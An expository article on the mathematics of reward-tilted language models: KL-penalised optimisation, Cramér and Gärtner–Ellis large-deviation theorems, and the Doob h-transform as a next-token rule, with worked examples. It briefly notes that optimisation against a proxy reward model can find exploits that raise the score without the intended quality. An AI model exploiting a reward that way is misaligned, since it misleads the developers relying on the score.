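# Large deviations and the Doob h-transform for reward-tilted language models

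## What do tilting a language model and a large deviation mean?

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It produces a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After the initial training, developers often adjust the model so that it gives higher probability to texts with a high score. In the standard set-up, the ideal result is an exponential tilt of the original model, which multiplies each text's probability by the exponential of its score and then rescales all the probabilities by one constant so that they sum to one.

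Large-deviation theory is the branch of probability that studies averages far from their expected value. It describes how fast the probability of such an average shrinks as the number of terms grows. Its main tool is also the exponential tilt, which is why a theory with roots in insurance mathematics is relevant to language models. The Doob h-transform, another tool from probability, turns a tilt of whole texts into a rule for each token.

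### The tilted policy

Write x for the prompt and y = (y_1, …, y_T) for a reply of T tokens. The model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of the whole reply is the product:

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y_1 | x) · π_ref(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_ref(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions, which here are tokens. The reference policy π_ref is the language model before any optimisation against a reward.

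The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on pairs of texts to predict which one a person would prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective has the same form in both cases.

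Maximising expected reward alone works badly because the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They list reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Real reward models are also only proxies, so optimisation can find exploits, which are features of a text that raise the learned reward without raising what its designers wanted to measure.

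Developers therefore charge the new policy π for moving away from the reference policy. The charge is proportional to the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ],

which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over texts that π generates. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL-penalised objective is then

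J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of departure. Besides preserving variety, the charge keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data, a reason that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for it.

The best possible π has a closed form. Let η = 1/β, the tilt strength, and define the tilted policy

π_η(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = E_ref[ exp(η r(x, y)) ].

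The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that π_η is the optimum, put both terms of J under one expectation and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log π(y | x) − log( π_ref(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)) ) ]

The product inside the second logarithm equals Z(x) · π_η(y | x), by definition. Substituting gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_η) + β log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it is zero only at π = π_η. So the tilted policy is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z(x). This is the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), and the only substantial fact it uses is that a KL divergence cannot be negative. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives a group of related results from the same fact. The only condition is that Z(x) is finite, which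 is always true when the reward has an upper bound. Dymetman also notes that control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers had this formula well before language-model researchers rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference policy gives three possible replies probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, so η = 2, the tilted probabilities are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. At β = 0.1, so η = 10, the third reply has more than 99.9% of the probability. As β falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward replies that the reference policy can produce, and as β grows, the policy returns to the reference. The formula depends only on reference probabilities and rewards, so the third reply's tilted probability is the same whether its reward reflects quality or an exploit.

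Some papers set a limit on the KL divergence instead of fixing a penalty coefficient. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, maximise the expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ. The solution is again a tilted policy, with the tilt strength chosen so that the KL divergence equals Δ. Notation varies in this literature. For instance, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, write β for the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, which is η here.

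The tilted policy π_η is an ideal that a trained network may not reach. Common algorithms optimise surrogates of J, and Korbak and colleagues add that a network of the given form may be unable to represent π_η.

### Terminal and additive rewards

A terminal reward is a single score for the finished text, usually within fixed bounds. For example, a checker might return 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Reward-model scores are usually terminal too. In the token-level set-up that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score is given at the end of the reply, while the KL penalty applies to every token. The penalty can be split across tokens because each model's probability for the reply is a product of token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the two is a sum of log-ratios, one per token.

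An additive reward is a sum of one contribution per token. For example, a repetition penalty might subtract 1 whenever a token equals the one before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar name repetition penalties and attribute control as applications where such local rewards arise.

Terminal and additive rewards behave differently as texts get longer. If η = 5 and the terminal reward is between 0 and 1, tilting changes the odds between any two replies by a factor of at most e^5, about 148, regardless of their length. With an additive reward of up to 1 per token, the factor can reach e^(5T) for replies of T tokens. Large-deviation theory describes what happens as T grows without limit, so it applies directly to additive rewards, but its relevance to terminal rewards is much less obvious.

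### Cramér's theorem and a coin

Suppose, for now, that every token is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and that token i contributes a reward r_i with mean μ. Let S_T = (r_1 + … + r_T)/T be the average reward. By the law of large numbers, S_T converges to μ as T grows. The central limit theorem describes its ordinary fluctuations around μ, which are of size 1/√T. Neither theorem gives the probability that S_T is still at least a fixed distance from μ when T is large.

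The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér met this question in insurance, where a company wants the probability that its total claims come out far above expectation. His answer dates from 1938, and Hugo Touchette has translated the paper as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018). The theorem uses two functions. The first is the cumulant generating function of a single token's reward,

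Λ(η) = log E[ exp(η r_1) ].

The second is its Legendre transform, the rate function:

I(a) = max over η of { η a − Λ(η) }

(strictly a supremum, since at the edges of the range no single η need attain it). Cramér's theorem is that, for a above μ,

P(S_T ≥ a) ≈ exp(−T · I(a)),

where the sign ≈ means that the two sides agree up to factors that vary more slowly than exponentially in T. The rate function is zero at μ and positive elsewhere. Cramér required Λ to be finite for η near zero, which always holds with a finite vocabulary and finite rewards. He also imposed a smoothness condition that coin flips fail, but the modern version of the theorem does without it.

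Take a fair coin as the reference policy, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then Λ(η) = log((1 + e^η)/2), and the rate function works out as

I(a) = a log(2a) + (1 − a) log(2(1 − a)).

For an average of 0.8, the maximising η is log 4 ≈ 1.39 and I(0.8) ≈ 0.193. The exact probabilities of at least 80% heads approach this exponent slowly:

| Flips (T) | P(at least 80% heads) | −(1/T) log P |
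|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.291 |
| 100 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.213 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸⁶ | 0.196 |
| limit | | 0.193 |

The bell curve of the central limit theorem gives an exponent of 0.180, which is close to the correct value but overstates the probability by a factor of more than 100,000 at a thousand flips. Large-deviation estimates are much more reliable for the exponent than for the factor multiplying the exponential. For example, exp(−T · I) is about eight times too large at T = 100 because it omits a factor of order 1/√T that Cramér's expansion includes.

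The exponent comes from tilting the coin. At η = log 4, heads has weight ½ · 4 and tails ½ · 1, so the tilted coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Any particular sequence with 80 heads in 100 flips has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the fair coin and 0.8⁸⁰ · 0.2²⁰ under the tilted one. The fair coin's probability is smaller by a factor of e^(−19.3), which is exp(−100 · I(0.8)). Getting exactly 80 heads is typical for the tilted coin and has probability about 0.1, so the fair coin's chance of it is about 0.1 · e^(−19.3). Cramér's proof relies on the same change of distribution.

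Flips of a fair coin also look like flips of the tilted coin if we keep only the runs with unusually many heads. Among runs of 100 fair flips with at least 80 heads, the first flip is heads 80.3% of the time. Among runs with exactly 80 heads, two given flips are both heads with probability (80 · 79)/(100 · 99) = 0.638, compared with 0.64 for two independent flips of the tilted coin.

Probabilists call this the Gibbs conditioning principle. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) presents a version for independent draws, conditioned on their average being at least a. As the number of draws grows, the conditional distribution of a single draw converges in KL divergence to a limit. That limit is the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among those with a mean of at least a. For the coin, it is the tilted coin.

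The coin can also be treated as a language model with two tokens. If it is trained to the optimum with β = 1/log 4 ≈ 0.72, its tilted policy over 100-token texts is 100 independent tilted coins, a special case of a result that Yang and colleagues prove for independent tokens and additive rewards. The expected reward rises from 50 to 80, and the total KL is 100 · 0.193 = 19.3 nats, the same as the exponent above. This match is exact and holds in general because, as Dymetman shows, the Legendre transform of Λ at a equals the KL divergence between the tilted distribution with mean a and the original one. So I(a) is both the exponent, per token, of the probability that a text sampled from the reference policy reaches an average reward of a, and the lowest KL rate (KL per token) at which any policy can reach an expected average reward of a.

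### The general definition, and the trouble with independence

Cramér's theorem is one instance of a wider pattern. A large-deviation principle is the statement that the probability of an atypical average falls exponentially in the length, at a speed that a rate function fixes. In the informal version of Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, the limit of −(1/T) log P(S_T = a) exists and equals I(a), with P a probability density. The full definition uses sets of values. S_T satisfies a large-deviation principle with rate function I if, for every (measurable) set B,

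−inf_{a in B°} I(a) ≤ lim inf (1/T) log P(S_T ∈ B) ≤ lim sup (1/T) log P(S_T ∈ B) ≤ −inf_{a in B̄} I(a),

where B° is B without its boundary, B̄ is B with its boundary, and the limits are for T → ∞. The usual definition also asks that the values of a with I(a) ≤ c form a closed and bounded set for each finite c. For most sets of practical interest the two outer bounds coincide.

An infimum appears because the most likely way to land in B dominates the probability of B. For the coin with B = [0.8, 1], the exponent is 0.193 at 0.8 and 0.368 at 0.9, so in 100 flips, getting 90 heads is less likely than getting 80 by a factor of roughly e^17.5. Nearly every run that lands in B therefore has a fraction of heads close to 0.8.

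This definition does not require independence. Cramér's theorem does, but the tokens in a text depend on each other. "Francisco" is likely after "San" but not after "the", and an opening bracket makes a closing one almost certain later. A model with independent tokens would draw every word from the same distribution regardless of what came before, so its output would be incoherent. Yang and colleagues present independence as a simplification that may not reflect real cases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar start their paper from the fact that it fails.

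Cramér's formula can fail when flips are dependent. Suppose a coin's first flip is fair and each later flip repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Each flip on its own is still heads half the time, so Λ, which is computed from a single flip, is the same as for independent fair flips, and Cramér's formula would give the same rate function. But ten heads in a row now have probability ½ · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.001 for independent flips. The formula fails because E[exp(η(r_1 + … + r_T))] no longer factorises into T equal factors. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem does not need this factorisation, because it uses the growth rate of the whole expectation. Dependence also complicates the tilt. Heads now makes heads more likely later, so a token's tilted probability depends on the rewards it leads to as well as on its own reward.

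## How does a score for the whole text become a rule for the next token?

The tilted policy π_η is a distribution over finished texts, but a language model has to choose each token before the rest of the text is written. Any distribution over texts determines next-token probabilities, so π_η does too. Its probability for a token is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that measures how much the token improves the chances of a high-scoring text.

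### The h-function

Fix the prompt x and write y_{≤t} for the first t tokens of the reply. (A reply that stops early counts as padded to length T.) The h-function is

h_t(y_{≤t}) = E_ref[ exp(η r(x, y)) | y_{≤t} ].

With the first t tokens fixed, h_t is the average of exp(η r) over every way the reference policy could finish the text, each weighted by its probability. Before the first token, this is an average over all texts, so h_0 is the constant Z(x). After the last token, nothing is left to average, so h_T = exp(η r(x, y)).

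Averaging over all endings gives the same number as averaging first over the endings that follow each next token a, and then over a:

h_t(y_{≤t}) = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · h_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a)

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. When tokens are sampled from the reference policy, h is a martingale. A single token can change h a lot, but the average change is zero.

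Now take the probability that a text from the tilted policy begins with y_{≤t}. It is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(η r(x, y)) / h_0 over all texts y with that beginning. The factor π_ref(y_{≤t}) is common to every term, and what remains is the average that defines h_t:

π_η(y_{≤t}) = π_ref(y_{≤t}) · h_t(y_{≤t}) / h_0

So h_t / h_0 is the factor by which tilting changes the probability of a beginning. The probability of a next token is the probability of the longer beginning divided by that of the shorter one, which gives

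π_η(a | y_{≤t}) = π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · h_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a) / h_t(y_{≤t}).

The Doob h-transform multiplies each next-token probability by the ratio of h after the token to h before it. The new probabilities sum to one because h is a martingale. When we multiply these ratios along a whole text, every h except the first and last cancels, leaving h_T / h_0 = exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x), which is the tilt of the whole text we started from.

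Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the same rule for Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the present one. The derivation above does not assume this of the tokens. Any language model is also a Markov chain if the state is the entire text so far. The number of states then grows exponentially with length, so nobody can tabulate h for a real model, and practical methods have to estimate it.

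The denominator h_t is the same for every candidate token, so only differences in h_{t+1} between candidates matter. *Q-Steer* (2026), a paper on steering models that write molecules as token strings, notes that a value shared by all next tokens cannot change their relative probabilities. Adding a constant to the reward also leaves these probabilities unchanged. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses this to work without a reward model. Under the usual (Bradley–Terry) model of preferences, the log-odds that people prefer one text to a fixed comparison text equal the difference between the two rewards. The comparison text's reward is a constant that cancels, so preference probabilities are enough to apply the rule.

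### A two-token example

Suppose a reply has two tokens. The reference policy picks A first with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The second token makes the reply a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0), and success has probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. Let exp(η) = 11, so that η ≈ 2.40 and β ≈ 0.42. Then

- h(A) = 0.1 · 11 + 0.9 · 1 = 2
- h(B) = 0.6 · 11 + 0.4 · 1 = 7
- h_0 = 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 7 = 2.5

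The tilted policy therefore picks B with probability 0.1 · 7/2.5 = 0.28 and A with probability 0.9 · 2/2.5 = 0.72. For the second token, success now has probability 0.1 · 11/2 = 0.55 after A and 0.6 · 11/7 ≈ 0.94 after B. Multiplying along each path gives the same result as tilting the four finished texts directly:

| Text | Reference probability | exp(η r) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
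| A, success | 0.09 | 11 | 0.396 |
| A, failure | 0.81 | 1 | 0.324 |
| B, success | 0.06 | 11 | 0.264 |
| B, failure | 0.04 | 1 | 0.016 |

The chance of success rises from 0.15 to 0.66. B becomes 2.8 times as likely because it leads to success more often than A, even though the first token itself earns no reward. Most replies still begin with A. Successful replies still split 60 to 40 between A and B, as under the reference policy, because they all have the same reward and the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same number.

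### The soft value

The h-function is an average of exponentials, which makes its size hard to interpret. The soft value

V_t = (1/η) log h_t

puts it on the scale of the reward. In the example V is 0.29 after A, 0.81 after B and 0.38 at the start. At the start it equals β log Z(x), the maximum of the KL-penalised objective, and one can check this by hand. The tilted policy has expected reward 0.66 and a total KL of 0.67 nats, and 0.66 − 0.42 · 0.67 ≈ 0.38.

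The same holds in the middle of a text. As Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out, V_t is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from this point on, after the charge for its remaining KL divergence. In terms of the soft value, the next-token rule becomes

π_η(a | y_{≤t}) = π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · exp( η (V_{t+1} − V_t) ),

so the tilted policy raises the probability of exactly those tokens that raise the soft value. (Notation differs here too. Zhou and Bobbili with their colleagues write η for the KL coefficient, which is β here, while Lu writes β for η.)

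### Rewards for each token

With an additive reward, choosing token a after y_{≤t} earns a contribution r_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a) at once. The h-function then counts only the contributions still to come. One can compute it backwards from the end of the text, starting with h_T = 1:

h_t(y_{≤t}) = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · exp( η r_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a) ) · h_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a)

The tilted probability of token a is its term in this sum divided by the sum. Here h_t alone is no longer a martingale, but h_t multiplied by exp(η × reward so far) is. When the reward is terminal, every contribution except the last is zero, and the two definitions of h agree everywhere before the final token.

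Taking logarithms turns the recursion into

V_t(y_{≤t}) = (1/η) log Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · exp( η [ r_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a) + V_{t+1}(y_{≤t}, a) ] ).

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation maximizes immediate reward plus future value over actions, and this one replaces the maximum with a smoothed version weighted by the reference policy.

Zhou and colleagues show that the recursion unrolls into a single expectation,

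V_t = (1/η) log E_ref[ exp(η × reward to come) | y_{≤t} ],

and they credit the result to earlier papers from 2018 and 2024. It depends on the fact that adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome. In other decision problems the environment responds at random, and a policy can change its own choices but cannot change the odds of the response. The optimal policy's soft Bellman equation then averages V over the responses, whereas a tilt of the whole history would average exp(ηV) and make lucky responses more likely. A language model that reads search results in the middle of a text faces this difficulty, unless its choices determine the results.

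*DPRM* (2026) uses the h-transform in diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and can fill them in any order, to choose which position to fill next. If the token for that position is still sampled at random with its original probabilities, the finished texts need not follow the tilted distribution.

### Why the immediate reward is not enough

A simpler rule would multiply each next-token probability by the exponential of that token's own reward and rescale. Take again the coin whose first flip is fair and whose later flips repeat the one before with probability 0.9. Let it run for three flips, with a reward of 1 for each heads and exp(η) = 4. Working backwards, with one flip left,

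- h_2(heads) = 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 = 3.7
- h_2(tails) = 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 = 1.3

and with two flips left,

- h_1(heads) = 0.9 · 4 · 3.7 + 0.1 · 1.3 = 13.45
- h_1(tails) = 0.1 · 4 · 3.7 + 0.9 · 1.3 = 2.65

At the start, h_0 = ½ · 4 · 13.45 + ½ · 2.65 ≈ 28.2. The two rules then compare as follows:

| | h-transform | Immediate reward only |
|---|---|---|
| First flip is heads | 0.953 | 0.800 |
| Second is heads, after heads | 0.990 | 0.973 |
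| Third is heads, after heads | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| All three are heads | 0.918 | 0.757 |

They agree on the last flip, which has no future. The largest gap is at the first flip, because heads there makes heads more likely at both later flips. The h-transform also treats the second and third flips differently, although the coin behaves the same way at both, since h depends on how many flips remain. (In a long text this dependence fades away from the end.)

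The immediate rule fails because it rescales by a divisor that depends on the earlier tokens. It divides by 3.7 after heads and by 1.3 after tails, while the true tilt divides every sequence by the same Z(x). When tokens are independent and their rewards do not depend on earlier tokens, the divisor is the same whatever came before, so the immediate rule is exact. That is why tilting each flip separately was correct for the ordinary coin.

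For a terminal reward, the immediate rule changes only the last token's probabilities. In the example with A and B, it would keep the probability of B at 0.1 and change only the probabilities for the second token, so the probability of success would rise to 0.59 instead of 0.66.

### Weak and strong tilts

When η is small, exp(η r) is close to 1 + η r. Then h_t is close to 1 + η E_ref[ r | y_{≤t} ], and the soft value is close to the ordinary expected reward when the reference policy finishes the text. The next-token rule becomes, to first order,

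π_η(a | y_{≤t}) ≈ π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · ( 1 + η [ expected reward after a − expected reward before a ] ).

When η is large, the texts with the highest reachable reward r_max dominate the average, so h_t is close to exp(η r_max) times the probability that the reference policy goes on to reach r_max. In the ratio the exponential cancels:

π_η(a | y_{≤t}) → π_ref(a | y_{≤t}) · P_ref(best score | y_{≤t}, a) / P_ref(best score | y_{≤t})

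By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the reference policy's next-token probability given that the text will get the best score. The example passes from one limit to the other:

| exp(η) | V after A | V after B | P(first token is B) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 101 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
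| limit | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

B's probability never exceeds 0.40, however strong the tilt. Success is possible after either token, so both have a soft value of 1 in the limit, and their probabilities then depend only on how often the reference policy chooses each token and goes on to succeed.

Some methods replace the soft value with the ordinary expected reward at every η, which is correct only for weak tilts. In the example, this gives B a probability of 0.27 at exp(η) = 11, close to the correct 0.28. At exp(η) = 101 it gives 0.53 instead of 0.38, and the probability approaches 1 as η grows. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to two earlier methods, controlled decoding and value-augmented sampling, and construct simple problems in which both provably fail to maximise the reward or to stay close to the reference policy.

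The expected reward also doesn't reflect the spread of rewards. Suppose token C always leads to a reward of 0.5, while token D leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are equal, but at exp(η) = 11, h is √11 ≈ 3.3 after C and 6 after D. The tilted policy raises D's probability relative to C's because it can also tilt the later tokens that determine whether the reward is 0 or 1.

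### Doob's conditioned process

Joseph Doob, the American probabilist after whom the transform is named, asked how a random process behaves given that it leaves a region through a particular part of the boundary (Chetrite and Touchette, 2014, *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations*). His first case was Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, on an interval from 0 to ℓ, conditioned to leave at ℓ.

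The random walk itself shows the idea. A gambler with k coins wins or loses one coin per round with equal probability, and stops at 0 or at ℓ. The chance of reaching ℓ first is h(k) = k/ℓ, which is the average of its values at k − 1 and k + 1, so h is a martingale along the walk. Given that the gambler does reach ℓ, the h-transform makes the probability of winning the next round

½ · h(k+1)/h(k) = (k + 1)/(2k).

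With one coin left, the conditioned probability of winning the next round is 1, since a loss would end the game at 0. With two coins it is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.55. With k coins, the conditioned walk rises by 1/k per round on average. Brownian motion conditioned in the same way has drift 1/x at height x and is called a Bessel process. The drift does not depend on ℓ, so letting ℓ go to infinity gives Brownian motion conditioned never to return to 0.

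Chetrite and Touchette also condition a process on its position at a fixed final time. In that case, h depends on both the current position and the time remaining. A language model with a terminal reward is closer to this case, because the text is scored when it ends.

The derivation works for any weight that is never negative and has a positive average, not just exp(η r). Conditioning is the case where the weight is 1 for texts in some set E and 0 for all others. The h-function is then the probability that the text will end up in E, and the tilted policy is the reference policy conditioned on E.

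Conversely, every tilt by a bounded reward is a conditioning with some added randomness. If we draw texts from the reference policy and keep each one with probability exp(η(r − r_max)), the kept texts follow π_η exactly, and h_t is proportional to the probability that a text with this beginning is kept. In the example, we keep every success and each failure with probability 1/11, so a text that begins with A is kept with probability 2/11 and one that begins with B with probability 7/11.

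Developers use the 0/1 case when they need output in a fixed format, such as valid computer code. They commonly use masking, which sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text can follow it and rescales the rest. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give an example where masking produces valid strings in the wrong proportions. Only the strings "a" and "ba" are valid. The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4, then completes a valid string with probability 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". Masking doesn't change the first token's probabilities, because either choice could still lead to a valid string, so 40% of outputs are "ba". Without masking, "ba" would make up only 0.004/0.064, or about 6%, of the model's valid outputs. The h-transform preserves this share because it weights each token by the probability that the text will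 end up valid, whereas masking only checks whether that probability is zero. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking's error at a single step depends on how widely this probability varies among the permitted tokens.

### The transform in recent work

Doob's name now appears often in work on diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise in many steps. The partly denoised sample takes the place of the partial text. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) defines the "Doob h-function" of such a sample as the expected exponential of the final reward, the same formula as above, and calls it intractable in general. *D-DOIT* (2026) applies the transform to diffusion models for discrete sequences, where computing h exactly would require finishing the sequence from every candidate next state.

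*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the transform to define a process reward, a score for a language model's unfinished chain of reasoning. This score is the soft value. Multiplying each step's probability by the ratio of h after the step to h before it reproduces the tilted distribution over whole chains. The paper models reasoning as a small tree-shaped Markov chain whose states stand for logical steps.

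The identity is correct, but two of the claims about it are weaker. Bu and colleagues argue that picking the candidate step with the highest soft value is the same as picking the one with the highest expected reward, because logarithm and exponential are increasing functions. This is true for rewards of 0 or 1, because h then rises with the probability of success, but it fails for graded rewards, as C and D show. Their definition uses a graded reward.

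Their simulation does not match the definition either. The chain that is easy for the reference model has an expected correctness of 0.73, and each hard chain has at most 0.13, so a tilt towards expected correctness must raise the ratio of easy to hard chains at any positive η. In the simulated samples, that ratio falls from about 2.7 to about 0.5. The step-by-step sampler, which approximates the exact rule, was evidently not drawing from the tilted distribution.

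## What replaces Cramér's theorem when each token depends on earlier ones?

Write R_T = r_1 + … + r_T for the total reward of a text. When tokens depend on each other, the expectation E_ref[exp(η R_T)] often still grows exponentially with T, but the growth rate depends on how tokens follow one another. The scaled cumulant generating function is this growth rate:

Λ(η) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) log E_ref[ exp(η R_T) ]

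For independent tokens, Λ(η) equals log E[exp(η r_1)], the function in Cramér's theorem. In general, Λ is convex with Λ(0) = 0. If Λ is differentiable at zero, its slope there is the long-run average reward under the reference policy.

### The Gärtner–Ellis theorem

Gärtner proved the first version of the replacement for Cramér's theorem in 1977, and Ellis generalised it in 1984. In the form that Prochno (2024), in *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis*, gives, the hypotheses are about Λ alone:

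- The limit Λ(η) exists for every η, with +∞ as a permitted value.
- Λ is finite on an open interval around zero.
- Λ is differentiable in the interior of its domain, the set of η where it is finite.
- Λ is steep, which means that its slope grows without limit as η approaches an edge of the domain. If Λ is finite everywhere, there is no edge and nothing to check.

A technical condition, lower semicontinuity, also excludes certain jumps at the edge. The average reward S_T = R_T/T then satisfies a large-deviation principle, with the same formula for the rate function as before:

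I(a) = sup over η of { η a − Λ(η) }

The hypotheses do not assume independence or any particular form of dependence. Burenev and colleagues describe computing Λ as the real difficulty in finding a rate function.

Most of the hypotheses hold automatically when each token's reward lies between −c and c. The total reward is then at most cT in absolute value, so Λ(η) lies between −c|η| and c|η|. Λ is therefore finite everywhere, and it is continuous because it is convex. We still have to check that the limit exists and that Λ is differentiable.

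Steepness matters when rewards are unbounded. If each token independently contributes an exponentially distributed reward with mean μ, then Λ(η) = −log(1 − μη) for η < 1/μ and Λ(η) = ∞ for η ≥ 1/μ. The slope, μ/(1 − μη), goes to infinity as η approaches 1/μ from below, so this Λ is steep.

### Why the theorem holds

The upper bound comes from Chernoff's inequality. For η ≥ 0, the quantity exp(η(R_T − aT)) is at least 1 whenever S_T ≥ a, and it is never negative. Its expectation is therefore at least the probability that S_T ≥ a:

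P(S_T ≥ a) ≤ exp(−η a T) · E_ref[ exp(η R_T) ]

Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives an exponent of at most −(ηa − Λ(η)) in the limit. Choosing the η that minimizes this bound gives −I(a) for any a above the mean. The same argument with negative η covers averages below the mean, and neither case requires Λ to be differentiable.

*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* proves the theorem through relative entropy (another name for the KL divergence) instead. Conditioning the reference policy on an event E gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is exactly −log P(E). If E is the event that S_T is close to a, the conditioned policy has an expected total reward close to aT. Any policy with expected total reward aT has a KL divergence from the reference of at least ηaT − log E_ref[exp(η R_T)], because its KL divergence from the tilted policy cannot be negative. Applying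 this to the conditioned policy gives the upper bound on P(E) again.

The lower bound needs a change of measure, and the new measure is the tilted policy. The reference probability of a text is its tilted probability times E_ref[exp(η R_T)]/exp(η R_T). On texts whose average is within ε of a, the total reward is less than (a + ε)T, so for η ≥ 0

P_ref(|S_T − a| < ε) ≥ exp(−η(a + ε)T) · E_ref[ exp(η R_T) ] · P_η(|S_T − a| < ε).

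The first two factors give the exponent −(ηa − Λ(η)), apart from a term ηε that vanishes as ε shrinks. The last factor does not change the exponent if averages close to a are typical under the tilted policy.

Differentiability guarantees that the average under the tilted policy converges to a = Λ′(η). The tilted policy has its own scaled cumulant generating function, s ↦ Λ(η + s) − Λ(η). Chernoff's inequality then shows that averages above the right-hand slope of Λ at η, or below the left-hand slope, are exponentially unlikely under the tilted policy. If both slopes equal a, only averages near a remain likely. At a kink the slopes differ, and the argument shows only that the average ends up between them, as can happen when a text commits early to one of several modes. Steepness ensures that the slopes do not stop at a finite value, since no tilt would then be available for larger averages.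 Cramér's theorem holds without steepness, but Prochno notes that dependent sequences generally require it.

Some results still hold when Λ is differentiable only on part of its domain. A local version in *Entropic Fluctuations in Quantum Statistical Mechanics. An Introduction* (2011) assumes that Λ is differentiable between two values of η, one on either side of zero, and gives the exponent for all averages between the slopes of Λ at those values. Without differentiability, the formula for I may still be correct, but it needs another proof. *Statistical fluctuations under resetting* (2022) gives one for a class of processes that restart at random times.

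### Markov chains and the tilted matrix

Λ is computable when the text is a Markov chain with finitely many states. Let P_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and let r_ij be the reward for that move. The tilted matrix has entries

(G_η)_ij = P_ij · exp(η r_ij).

Let the starting state have distribution ν. For a text with two moves,

E_ref[ exp(η R_2) ] = Σ_{i,j,k} ν_i · P_ij exp(η r_ij) · P_jk exp(η r_jk) = Σ_{i,j,k} ν_i (G_η)_ij (G_η)_jk.

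Each move contributes one factor of G_η, and summing over the intermediate states is matrix multiplication, so the expectation for T moves is ν G_η^T **1**, where ν is a row vector and **1** is a column of ones. When rewards are additive, multiplying a column by G_η is also one step of the backward recursion for the h-function. Balasundaram and Rameshwar write the values of h_t for all states as the column G_η^{T−t} **1**.

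The growth rate follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Suppose that the chain can get from any state to any other, and that its returns to a state are not confined to multiples of some number greater than one. Then G_η has a positive eigenvalue ρ(η) that exceeds all its other eigenvalues in absolute value, and the corresponding eigenvectors have only positive entries. Repeated multiplication by G_η makes this eigenvalue dominate, so the expectation approaches c · ρ(η)^T for some positive constant c, and

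Λ(η) = log ρ(η).

The starting state affects c but not Λ. Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume that the first state follows the chain's stationary distribution, which is unnatural for the start of a reply but does not change this limit.

Finite chains of this kind satisfy every hypothesis of the Gärtner–Ellis theorem. In *Optimal Chernoff and Hoeffding Bounds for Finite State Markov Chains*, Moulos and Anantharam (2019) prove that ρ and Λ are analytic in η, which is much stronger than differentiable. They also show that Λ is strictly convex, except in degenerate cases where tilting changes nothing. In their example, the chain strictly alternates between two states with rewards +1 and −1, so the total reward stays near zero and no tilt can change the average reward.

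For the earlier example of a coin that repeats its previous flip with probability 0.9, the eigenvalue formula gives an exponent of 0.022 per flip for 80% heads, compared with 0.193 for independent fair flips.

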